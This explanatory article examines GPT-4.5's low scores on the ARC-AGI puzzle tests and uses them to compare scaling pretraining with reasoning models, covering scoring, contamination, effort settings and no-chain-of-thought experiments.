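# GPT-4.5's low ARC-AGI scores and what they show about scaling language models

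## What the ARC-AGI tests ask and what GPT-4.5 scored

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a family of AI tests made up of small puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now maintains the tests and scores commercial AI models on them. GPT-4.5 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It was the largest model OpenAI had released when it came out on 27 February 2025. GPT-4.5 solved about a tenth of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set and almost none in the second, while ordinary people solve around 60% of either.

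These scores became evidence in an argument over how to improve language models. For several years developers had improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. By early 2025 they were also training models to work through a problem at length before answering, and some of these models did far better on ARC-AGI. Chollet and the Foundation concluded that size alone does not give a model the ability to solve new problems.

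### A puzzle and how it is scored

A puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new input and produce the whole output grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give the usual number of pairs as two to five, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. Here is a miniature example, invented for illustration, in which digits stand for colours and 0 is the empty background:

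```
           Pair 1      Pair 2      Test

Input      0 2 0       3 0 0       0 5 0
           0 0 0       0 0 4       0 1 0
           0 0 0       0 0 0       6 0 0

Output     0 0 0       0 0 0         ?
           0 0 0       0 0 0
           0 2 0       3 0 4
```

In pair 1, a red cell (2) goes from the top row to the bottom row. The rule could be that the grid turns upside down, that the cell moves down two rows, or that it falls until something stops it. Of these rules, only falling fits pair 2, where the yellow cell (4) goes from the middle row to the bottom. Turning the grid over would have left it in the middle row, and moving it down two rows would have taken it off the grid. The test input has two coloured cells in one column, which neither pair has. If they stack like solid objects, the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, then 0 5 0, then 6 1 0.

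The tests allow two attempts because of doubts like this. ARC Prize (2025) explained in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2 that some puzzles are ambiguous on purpose, and a second attempt also allows for mistakes in the puzzles. A solver who thought the two falling cells would merge at the bottom could submit that grid first and the stacked one second, and still get full credit. The merged grid alone gets no credit, although eight of its nine cells are right, because only an exact match counts. If a puzzle has more than one test input, each correct output grid gets a share of the puzzle's credit, which is how a model can score 10.3% on a set of 100 puzzles.

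People taking these tests see coloured squares on a screen, while language models receive the grids as text, in arrays of integers much like the rows printed above, and have to answer in the same form. The text format may itself lower the models' scores.

### Why Chollet designed the test against memorization

A language model learns from so much text that a high score on an ordinary exam may only mean that the text contained the questions or similar ones. Chollet wanted a test on which such preparation would not help, so each puzzle has its own rule. Solvers need only what he calls core knowledge: object persistence, counting, symmetry, connectedness and the idea that agents pursue goals. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world. If the design works, the puzzles measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize compares its public training puzzles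 to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and its test puzzles to using those symbols to solve algebra problems.

Even puzzles with novel rules can end up in a model's training data once they are published. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out that solutions to the public evaluation puzzles are on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and that many developers train their models on GitHub data. The Foundation therefore scores commercial models on a semi-private set, which for ARC-AGI-1 is 100 unpublished puzzles added in mid-2024. The set is only semi-private because every test sends the puzzles through a company's interface, where some could leak.

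### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

By the end of 2024, the first set of puzzles had known faults. Chollet and colleagues report that entrants in a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of short programs until one reproduces the example pairs. The same 100 private puzzles were used in four contests, and entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores, each of which leaked a little information about the puzzles. The Foundation's human baseline for the private puzzles came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%.

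ARC-AGI-2 appeared on 24 March 2025, less than four weeks after GPT-4.5. It kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the puzzles harder. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles involve one transformation, and Chollet and colleagues give the example of falling objects. The newer puzzles tend to combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, the place of each object depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver must carry out every step in order. In a third, rectangles with different numbers of holes show which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes.

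The Foundation wrote many of these puzzles after studying where reasoning models failed. This is partly why such models scored low at the launch, so the fall from 76% to 4% is weaker evidence about AI in general than it might seem.

The Foundation also chose the puzzles differently. It dropped those that the 2020 contest entries had solved, and it tested candidates on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions for $115 to $150 plus $5 per correct puzzle. At least two people had to solve a puzzle within two attempts for it to be included in the test sets. The Foundation then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, so that average human accuracy differed between them by at most one percentage point. ARC-AGI-1 was not calibrated this way, and its public evaluation puzzles had turned out to be easier than its private ones.

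### GPT-4.5 and the two ways of scaling

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This was by far the most expensive stage until recently. Pretraining scaling means using a larger network, more text and more computation in this stage. A shorter stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

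In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is trained with further reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, and learns to write a long chain of thought before it replies. Writing this uses computation while the model is answering, known as test-time compute. Many reasoning models have an effort setting (low, medium or high) that controls how much they use. Chollet uses a wider term, test-time adaptation, for any method that changes a system's behaviour for the task in hand, including searching for a program that fits the examples or briefly retraining the model on them.

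GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says it "doesn't think before it responds" and groups it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a product of scaling pretraining, while o1 and o3-mini came from scaling reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reports that pretraining had by then begun to bring diminishing returns, and that GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's first major move in some time to improve its AI that way. ARC Prize classes GPT-4.5 as a "pure LLM" or "base LLM". The label is a little loose, since OpenAI (2025) states in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it used both of the ordinary kinds of post-training.

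OpenAI published neither GPT-4.5's size nor the amount of computation used to train it, so how much larger it was than GPT-4 is uncertain. In the system card, OpenAI calls GPT-4.5 its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", but this gain in efficiency does not mean that the model was ten times as large.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, against 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. But Epoch AI inferred the figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is also poorly suited to judging the effects of scaling, because it assumes that extra training raises scores. It would therefore underestimate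 the compute of a model that gained little from a lot of extra training.

The hardware suggests a larger training run. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, and estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is fairly ordinary for large training runs, they performed between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 6 to 27 times GPT-4's total. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). So GPT-4.5 was a real test of pretraining scaling, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the increase in compute was.

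### The scores

The table lists results ARC Prize published between December 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese reasoning model, and o3-mini is a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows both figures where ARC Prize later revised an ARC-AGI-2 score or another outlet reported a different one.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | about 5% | – | – |
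| GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 10.3% | 0.0% or 0.8% | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 15.8% | 0.3% or 1.3% | $0.08 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | about 35% | 0.0% or 3.0% | $0.41 |
| o3 (low) | Reasoning | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| o3 (medium) | Reasoning | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| o3 (high) | Reasoning | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.50 (ARC-AGI-1) |
| o3-preview (low compute) | Reasoning | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) | $200 |
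| Average person | Human | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| Human panel | Human | 98% | 100% | $17 |

The high-effort setting of o3 looks the cheapest because ARC Prize gave the low- and medium-effort costs for the longer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% before the high-effort test. GPT-4.5 cost more per puzzle than R1, although it wrote much less, because OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

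Two different systems have been called o3. OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test the first, now known as o3-preview, in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI confirmed for ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the o3 it released in April 2025 is a different model. The released model handles images as well as text, is tuned for chat and product use, and has less test-time compute. OpenAI included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in o3-preview's training. It said that it did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although some indirect exposure to the public puzzles is likely. The released o3 is the fairer comparison with GPT-4.5.

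In April the model often timed out at the high-effort setting and answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize declined to rank that result because the puzzles that came back first were the easier ones. The high-effort score of 60.8% comes from a later test, reported in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

In the human rows, the 60% on ARC-AGI-2 is the average score of the people tested, while the 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle. Puzzles were included only if they met this condition, so the 100% doesn't mean that any one person came close to solving them all. Most of the $17 went on attendance fees, and ARC Prize thinks the true cost of a human solution is closer to $2 to $5.

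With only 100 puzzles, GPT-4.5's score of 10.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-4.5 and R1 could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is too large for chance to explain at any o3 setting.

Published scores for GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-2 range from 0% to 1%. ARC Prize's launch table listed 0.0%, and The Decoder repeated that figure. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* gives 0.8%, and heise online's *New AGI test overwhelms AI models* gives 1%. One puzzle in 120 is 0.83%, so these scores differ by only one puzzle. The launch table listed R1 at 0.3%, while Tom's Guide, heise online and ARC Prize's own mid-year table all gave it 1.3%, so the launch table probably contained early results and 0.8% is the more likely score for GPT-4.5.

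It matters little which is right, because Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as meaningful, since a model can solve a puzzle or two by chance. By that standard, o3 at low and medium effort did no better than GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-2, and o3 at high effort scored only just above the threshold. The large differences between GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models of early 2025 are all on ARC-AGI-1.

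## Comparisons between models: the argument against pretraining scale and its limits

### The argument

Chollet made the case against pretraining scale in his talk *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*, given on 16 June 2025 at AI Startup School in San Francisco. He distinguished skill at familiar tasks from intelligence. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places. On this view, more training can add skill without adding intelligence.

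Chollet's evidence was the record on ARC-AGI-1. Between 2019 and the release of GPT-4.5, language models grew about 50,000-fold, according to getAbstract's summary of the talk. Over the same period, the scores of models that answer directly rose from 0% to about 10%. In 2024, developers turned to test-time adaptation and scores jumped, and o3-preview reached the human range. Chollet concluded that fluid intelligence comes from adapting to the task while answering, and that pretraining alone does not produce it. He compared GPT-4.5's 10% with a human score of more than 95%, which matches the score of the human panel rather than that of the average person.

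Chollet had explained in December 2024, in ARC Prize's post on o3-preview, why size should not help. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits best and runs it. In the earlier puzzle with the falling cells, a model that has stored a routine for dropping objects could fetch it and get the answer. But if each cell also had to take the colour of whatever it landed on, the model would have to join two routines into a new one, and Chollet holds that a model answering directly cannot do this. A reasoning model can, because its chain of thought is a program in plain language that it writes for the puzzle and then follows. He suggested that o3-preview searched through many such chains while some kind of evaluator judged them, though he admitted that this was speculation.

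Results from the ARC contests are also evidence against relying on pretraining scale. Chollet and colleagues estimate that base models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 score by any method was still only about 34% at the end of that period. During the 2024 contest the top score reached 55.5%, and all the leading teams used test-time adaptation. Even the winning entry of 2020, a program search with no language model, scored 17% on the semi-private puzzles, higher than GPT-4.5's score.

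Knoop put the conclusion more strongly in ARC Prize's comparison of reasoning systems, also from June 2025, writing that o3-preview "marked the end of AGI [artificial general intelligence] scaling exclusively through pre-training". He pointed out that every major laboratory now used chains of thought, even Anthropic, which he called a staunch proponent of pretraining scaling. To show how firmly people had believed in scale, he cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he thought was based on a supposed imminent danger from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, the same month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

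Knoop was right that SB 1047 relied on scale, since it determined which models it covered mainly by the computation and money spent on training them. But o3-preview's score is a poor argument against worrying about dangerous models. If models can gain abilities without a larger training run, a threshold based on training computation may miss some capable models, which would be a reason to use a different criterion.

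### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not expect GPT-4.5 to do well on tests like ARC-AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote at the launch that the model "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks", in a post that Axios quoted. OpenAI also argued in its launch announcement that pretraining and reasoning would help each other. It expected models like GPT-4.5, with more knowledge from pretraining, to be a stronger foundation for later reasoning models.

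Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended this view in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025). "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of," he said, adding that a model cannot learn to reason from scratch. He also denied that returns from scaling were diminishing. GPT-4.5 was the next order-of-magnitude step up from GPT-4, and he said it performed as OpenAI had projected from earlier models.

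OpenAI's own tests do show gains on problems that take several steps. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 71.4%, up from 53.6%. The small reasoning model o3-mini still beat it on both, with 87.3% on AIME and 79.7% on GPQA.

Chollet and OpenAI disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both think a system needs knowledge and a way to recombine it, and Chollet describes the pretrained model as the guide for o3's search. But unlike Chen, he thinks language models already have "more than enough" knowledge. If he is right, further pretraining should add little to a reasoning model's score, while on OpenAI's view it should add a good deal. GPT-4.5's score doesn't show which view is right, because GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model.

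### How much did scale add?

If Chollet's figure of 50,000 refers to training computation, it is about right. An OpenAI developer quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5* said that, by convention, each whole GPT number stood for a hundredfold increase. GPT-4.5 is two and a half numbers above GPT-2, which was released in 2019, so the convention implies a 100,000-fold increase.

A 50,000-fold increase is about 4.7 tenfold steps, so a rise from 0% to 10.3% is about 2 percentage points per step. At that rate, a non-reasoning model would need about 14 more tenfold steps to match even o3's low-effort score of 41%, and nobody could build such a model.

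Almost all of the gain behind this average came after GPT-4. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4 close to 0%, although by OpenAI's convention GPT-4 was a hundred times larger. GPT-4o then reached about 5% and GPT-4.5 about 10%. If Chen is right that GPT-4.5 was an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4, that tenfold increase brought about ten points, far more than the hundredfold increase before it.

Strict marking can produce a curve of this shape even when a model improves steadily. If a model gets each cell of a 100-cell answer grid right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole grid right only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). At 99% accuracy per cell, it gets the whole grid right 37% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real mistakes aren't independent, but it shows why a long stretch of scores near zero is weak evidence that nothing was improving. Strict marking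 may also have made the jump to reasoning models look more sudden than the underlying change.

Scale also cannot account for all ten points. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4o used less than twice GPT-4's training computation, so better data or better methods probably account for much of its gain. GPT-4.5 also differed from GPT-4o in its later training. OpenAI said it had scaled up post-training along with pretraining and had used new techniques that train large models on data derived from smaller ones.

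The scores are also too rough to support much of a trend. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well, the true rate being the share a model would solve given an endless supply of similar puzzles. With 100 puzzles, the intervals (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) are:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
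| GPT-4o | about 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | about 5.5% to 17.4% |
| o3 (low) | 41% | 31.9% to 50.8% |

GPT-4.5's true success rate may be double GPT-4o's or barely higher. Comparing the two models puzzle by puzzle would not establish an improvement either. In the most favourable case, GPT-4.5 solved every puzzle that GPT-4o solved and five others. But if two equally able models differed on five puzzles, one or the other would solve all five one time in sixteen. Only o3's interval does not overlap the other two.

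The scores support Chollet's weaker claim that making models larger, up to the size of GPT-4.5, did not by itself produce a good score on ARC-AGI-1. Two other non-reasoning models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored only 5.5% and 4.4%. The scores do not establish that further scaling would have been useless, because they are consistent both with no improvement from scale and with improvement that had just begun.

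ARC-AGI-2 added little to the argument at the time. If reasoning gives a model fluid intelligence, reasoning models should also do better on the harder puzzles, but in spring 2025 o3-mini and o3 at medium effort scored below the 5% noise threshold, as GPT-4.5 did. Knoop described such results as a "common and complete failure" and inferred that the reasoning systems shared some limitation. But a test that almost every model fails cannot rank the models that fail it, and in April 2025 ARC Prize itself called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive instrument.

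### What else separates GPT-4.5 from o3

A gap far too large to be chance can still have several causes. OpenAI has not published o3's size or training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how its pretrained network compares with GPT-4.5's. A reasoning model has also had extra reinforcement learning, which may have helped it as much as the extra thinking. Unlike a comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5, running one model at several reasoning efforts keeps the training fixed.

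The comparison with o3-preview is the weakest, although Chollet and Knoop emphasized it most. OpenAI trained that model on 300 of the 400 puzzles in ARC's public training set. This was legitimate, because the ARC Prize Foundation publishes those puzzles for people to train on. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training contributed to the model's 75.7% score.

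o3-preview also had more tries. ARC Prize ran it, at OpenAI's direction, with 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper test and 1,024 in the dearer one. Knoop describes the general method as generating several chains of thought and taking a vote or consensus among them. GPT-4.5 had no such help, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists it among models that answer in a single shot.

This criticism applies less to the released o3, which OpenAI says was not directly trained on ARC-AGI. Its medium-effort score of 53% may be slightly too low, because o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. A model can therefore score far above GPT-4.5 without deliberate training on the puzzles, though both models' training data may have included similar ones.

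Learning to reason before answering evidently helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek R1 scored only a little higher than GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, while o3 scored several times as high. ARC Prize observed in April 2025 that systems with a single chain of thought tended to level off at around 30%. It could not explain how o3 did so much better, but suggested that better sampling or some other improvement inside the model might explain the difference.

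Two models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, allow a closer comparison. Grok 3, the large model, scored 5.5% without reasoning. Grok 3 Mini, a much smaller model of the same generation, scored 16.5% with reasoning set to low. Each cost roughly one cent per puzzle to run. The model with less pretraining scale scored three times as high, so size cannot explain its advantage, whereas it conceivably could explain o3's. If the two models were equally good, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about one time in eighty. They may still have had different training data, and 16.5% is a modest score. This pair is better evidence for Chollet's argument than GPT-4.5 and o3 are, but it supports a smaller effect than the one he described.

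### The rise from 2025 to 2026

ARC-AGI-2 did not stay out of reach for long. The table follows some of the leading commercial models on ARC Prize's tests.

| Date of result | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53% | 3% |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 35.7% | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | – | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
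| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max effort) | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The December 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize's review of its 2025 contest. The figures for Anthropic's Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. In December 2024, Chollet thought o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a great deal of computation, and in June 2025 Knoop was confident that AGI still needed new ideas. By July 2026, two companies had models that scored above 90%.

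All the models in the table reason before they answer, so having a reasoning mode cannot explain why one scored 3% and another 95.8%. Possible explanations include longer or more efficient thinking, better reinforcement learning, better pretraining and more training on puzzles of this kind. Chollet's broader idea of test-time adaptation is compatible with the first two. It also covers the refinement systems of late 2025, in which software has a model revise its answers repeatedly. The best of these, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% when the best model on its own scored 37.6%. But the 2025 argument treated reasoning as what earlier models lacked, and most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 came after models had it.

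Some of the newer results also support OpenAI's view. Anthropic released three models of the same generation within about two weeks of each other in autumn 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest, scored 61.3%, Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. Two models from the company Thinking Machines show the same order, with 49.3% for Inkling 2 Mini and 81.7% for Inkling 2 Small. Among models that reason, the larger member of a family tends to do better, as one would expect if pretraining and reasoning complement each other. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither set of scores comes with model sizes or training recipes, and a developer may spend more on every stage of training for its best model.

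Small models have also improved greatly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, higher than the best commercial model had scored eight months before. Special-purpose systems can be even smaller. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that year's contest leaderboard. The contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles with a system that ran offline (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). These results support Chollet's point that a solver does not need a giant pretrained model to do well on the puzzles. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, since the contestants built their systems for this test.

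Chollet held to his view as scores rose. The abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The companies that trained the high-scoring models have published little that would confirm or refute him. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without indicating how much each contributed.

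## Experiments that change reasoning or pretraining separately

GPT-4.5 and o3 differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show which difference matters. Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest of the system fixed give better evidence about causes. For example, if the same trained network solves more puzzles when it reasons for longer, the longer reasoning caused the improvement.

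Solving a new puzzle may take both knowledge from pretraining and time to think, in which case removing either one will lower the score. So even if a model scores much lower with reasoning turned off, pretraining may still be important.

### One model at several efforts

ARC Prize tested the released o3 at different effort settings, which changes how much the model reasons but not its pretraining. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 41% at low effort and 60.8% at high effort, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But o3 still reasons at low effort, so these tests don't show how it would score if it answered without reasoning, as GPT-4.5 does. The 31-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 at low effort could come from reasoning or from any other difference between the two models.

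The effect of longer thinking is larger on harder puzzles. With no change to its network, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored 33.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 70.4% at medium and 85.0% at its highest setting.

ARC Prize reports that scores typically level off as thinking time grows. In its tests, Claude Opus 5 improved only from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 between high and maximum effort, and did not improve on ARC-AGI-1. This may be partly because it had few puzzles left to solve.

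Models seem to use much of the extra time to check their answers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and looks for another arrangement. They also found that higher settings use more text whether or not a puzzle needs it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

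Effort curves don't show how a model learned to use its reasoning time well, because changing the effort setting doesn't change the network that pretraining and reinforcement learning produced. A network trained differently might write just as much and gain far less from it.

### Thinking switched off

Switching thinking off altogether makes a reasoning model more like GPT-4.5, but it doesn't make it a non-reasoning model, because the network keeps whatever it learned from reinforcement learning. This difference matters for the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) that the newest base LLMs still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026.

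The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports how well two OpenAI models perform without a chain of thought ("CoT"). GPT-6 Astra was told to answer from recall. When some of the tests were repeated under the same settings, it produced no hidden reasoning in any of 71,000 samples. Most of the tests, including both sets of ARC puzzles, called for a single-token answer.

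| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

These figures are not comparable with GPT-4.5's 10.3%, because a whole output grid does not fit in one token, but the two models can be compared with each other because they faced the same questions. GPT-5.5's results fit the Foundation's statement fairly well, since it got almost nothing right on ARC-AGI-2 without thinking. GPT-6 Astra's results do not fit it, because the model correctly answered more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 questions with no written steps, although people need about five minutes on average for a puzzle from that set.

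This result counts against Chollet's December 2024 view that a model answering directly cannot combine stored routines into a new one. So do the results on chained lookups, where each answer supplies the next question and Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without error. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* counts both sets of ARC puzzles among the tasks that need such step-by-step reasoning, the group on which Astra improved most clearly.

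Chollet's view could still be right if Astra had practised on so many similar puzzles that few of the questions required a new combination. The scores also do not show that pretraining produced the improvement. OpenAI did not separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and training a model on long chains of thought may also teach it to do some of the steps internally.

The same post describes an experiment that separates the effect of extra computation from that of the content of a chain of thought. It adds a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on) after the question, which gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers, but no reasoning to read. On competition mathematics, counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10.0 to 14.6. The effects on other tests were mostly small, and on one test accuracy fell.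 For some problems, part of the benefit of thinking comes from the computation alone. The post does not report this experiment for the ARC puzzles.

They also tried to estimate Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Their estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. To get this range, they had to add ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assume that Astra would fail them all. Without these benchmarks, the fitted curve gives 2.5 hours. One reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption, and the raw accuracies are better evidence than the horizon.

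### GPT-6 Astra at effort "none" on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, gets no instructions, and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model at six effort settings and under two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass its moves back. The standard harness lets the model carry visible notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

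| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

A score of 96.7% at effort "none" does not prove that a model can master unfamiliar games without reasoning, because a game lasts many turns and the model can write notes on each one. The notes ARC Prize quotes include object positions, what the controls do, and multi-step plans, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. A model that writes a plan on one turn and follows it on the next is reasoning in text, whatever its effort setting. The game also responds to every move, so the model can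 correct a wrong guess.

The costs also count against quick, unreflective play. The "none" effort setting was the most expensive under both harnesses, and the runs at maximum effort cost the least. Thinking more before each move apparently saved more money than it cost.

Under the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with "low". ARC Prize does not explain this, but a possible reason is that the harness discards hidden reasoning and keeps only the model's notes. At "low", the model may do some of its thinking in the hidden reasoning, while at "none" it has to put everything it works out in the notes. The advantage disappears under the Provider Adapter, which keeps both hidden reasoning and notes. Counting the words in the notes at each setting would test this guess.

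OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. With its reasoning kept and old messages summarized instead of dropped, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much. The result shows that a fixed network can nearly triple its score when it can build on its earlier reasoning, but not how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both together.

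### Search and retraining around a model

Researchers can also leave a non-reasoning model as it is and build a search around it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, did this with GPT-4o in June 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. His system had GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle. On the earlier puzzle with the falling cells, the method would go like this:

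1. GPT-4o sees the example pairs, proposes a rule and writes it as a program. Random variation makes the attempts differ. One program turns the grid upside down, another moves every cell down two rows, and a third drops each cell until something stops it.
2. The computer runs every program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. The program that turns the grid over reproduces pair 1 but puts the yellow cell of pair 2 in the wrong row.
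3. GPT-4o sees what the most promising faulty programs produced, next to what they should have produced, and tries to repair them.
4. The programs that do best on the examples run on the test input, and the system submits the answers that most of them agree on.

Greenblatt's system, which used GPT-4o to write programs, scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o answering directly had scored about 5%. The system's score was roughly four times GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-4o is a smaller and older model. GPT-4o must therefore have known enough to write correct programs for many puzzles that it could not solve directly.

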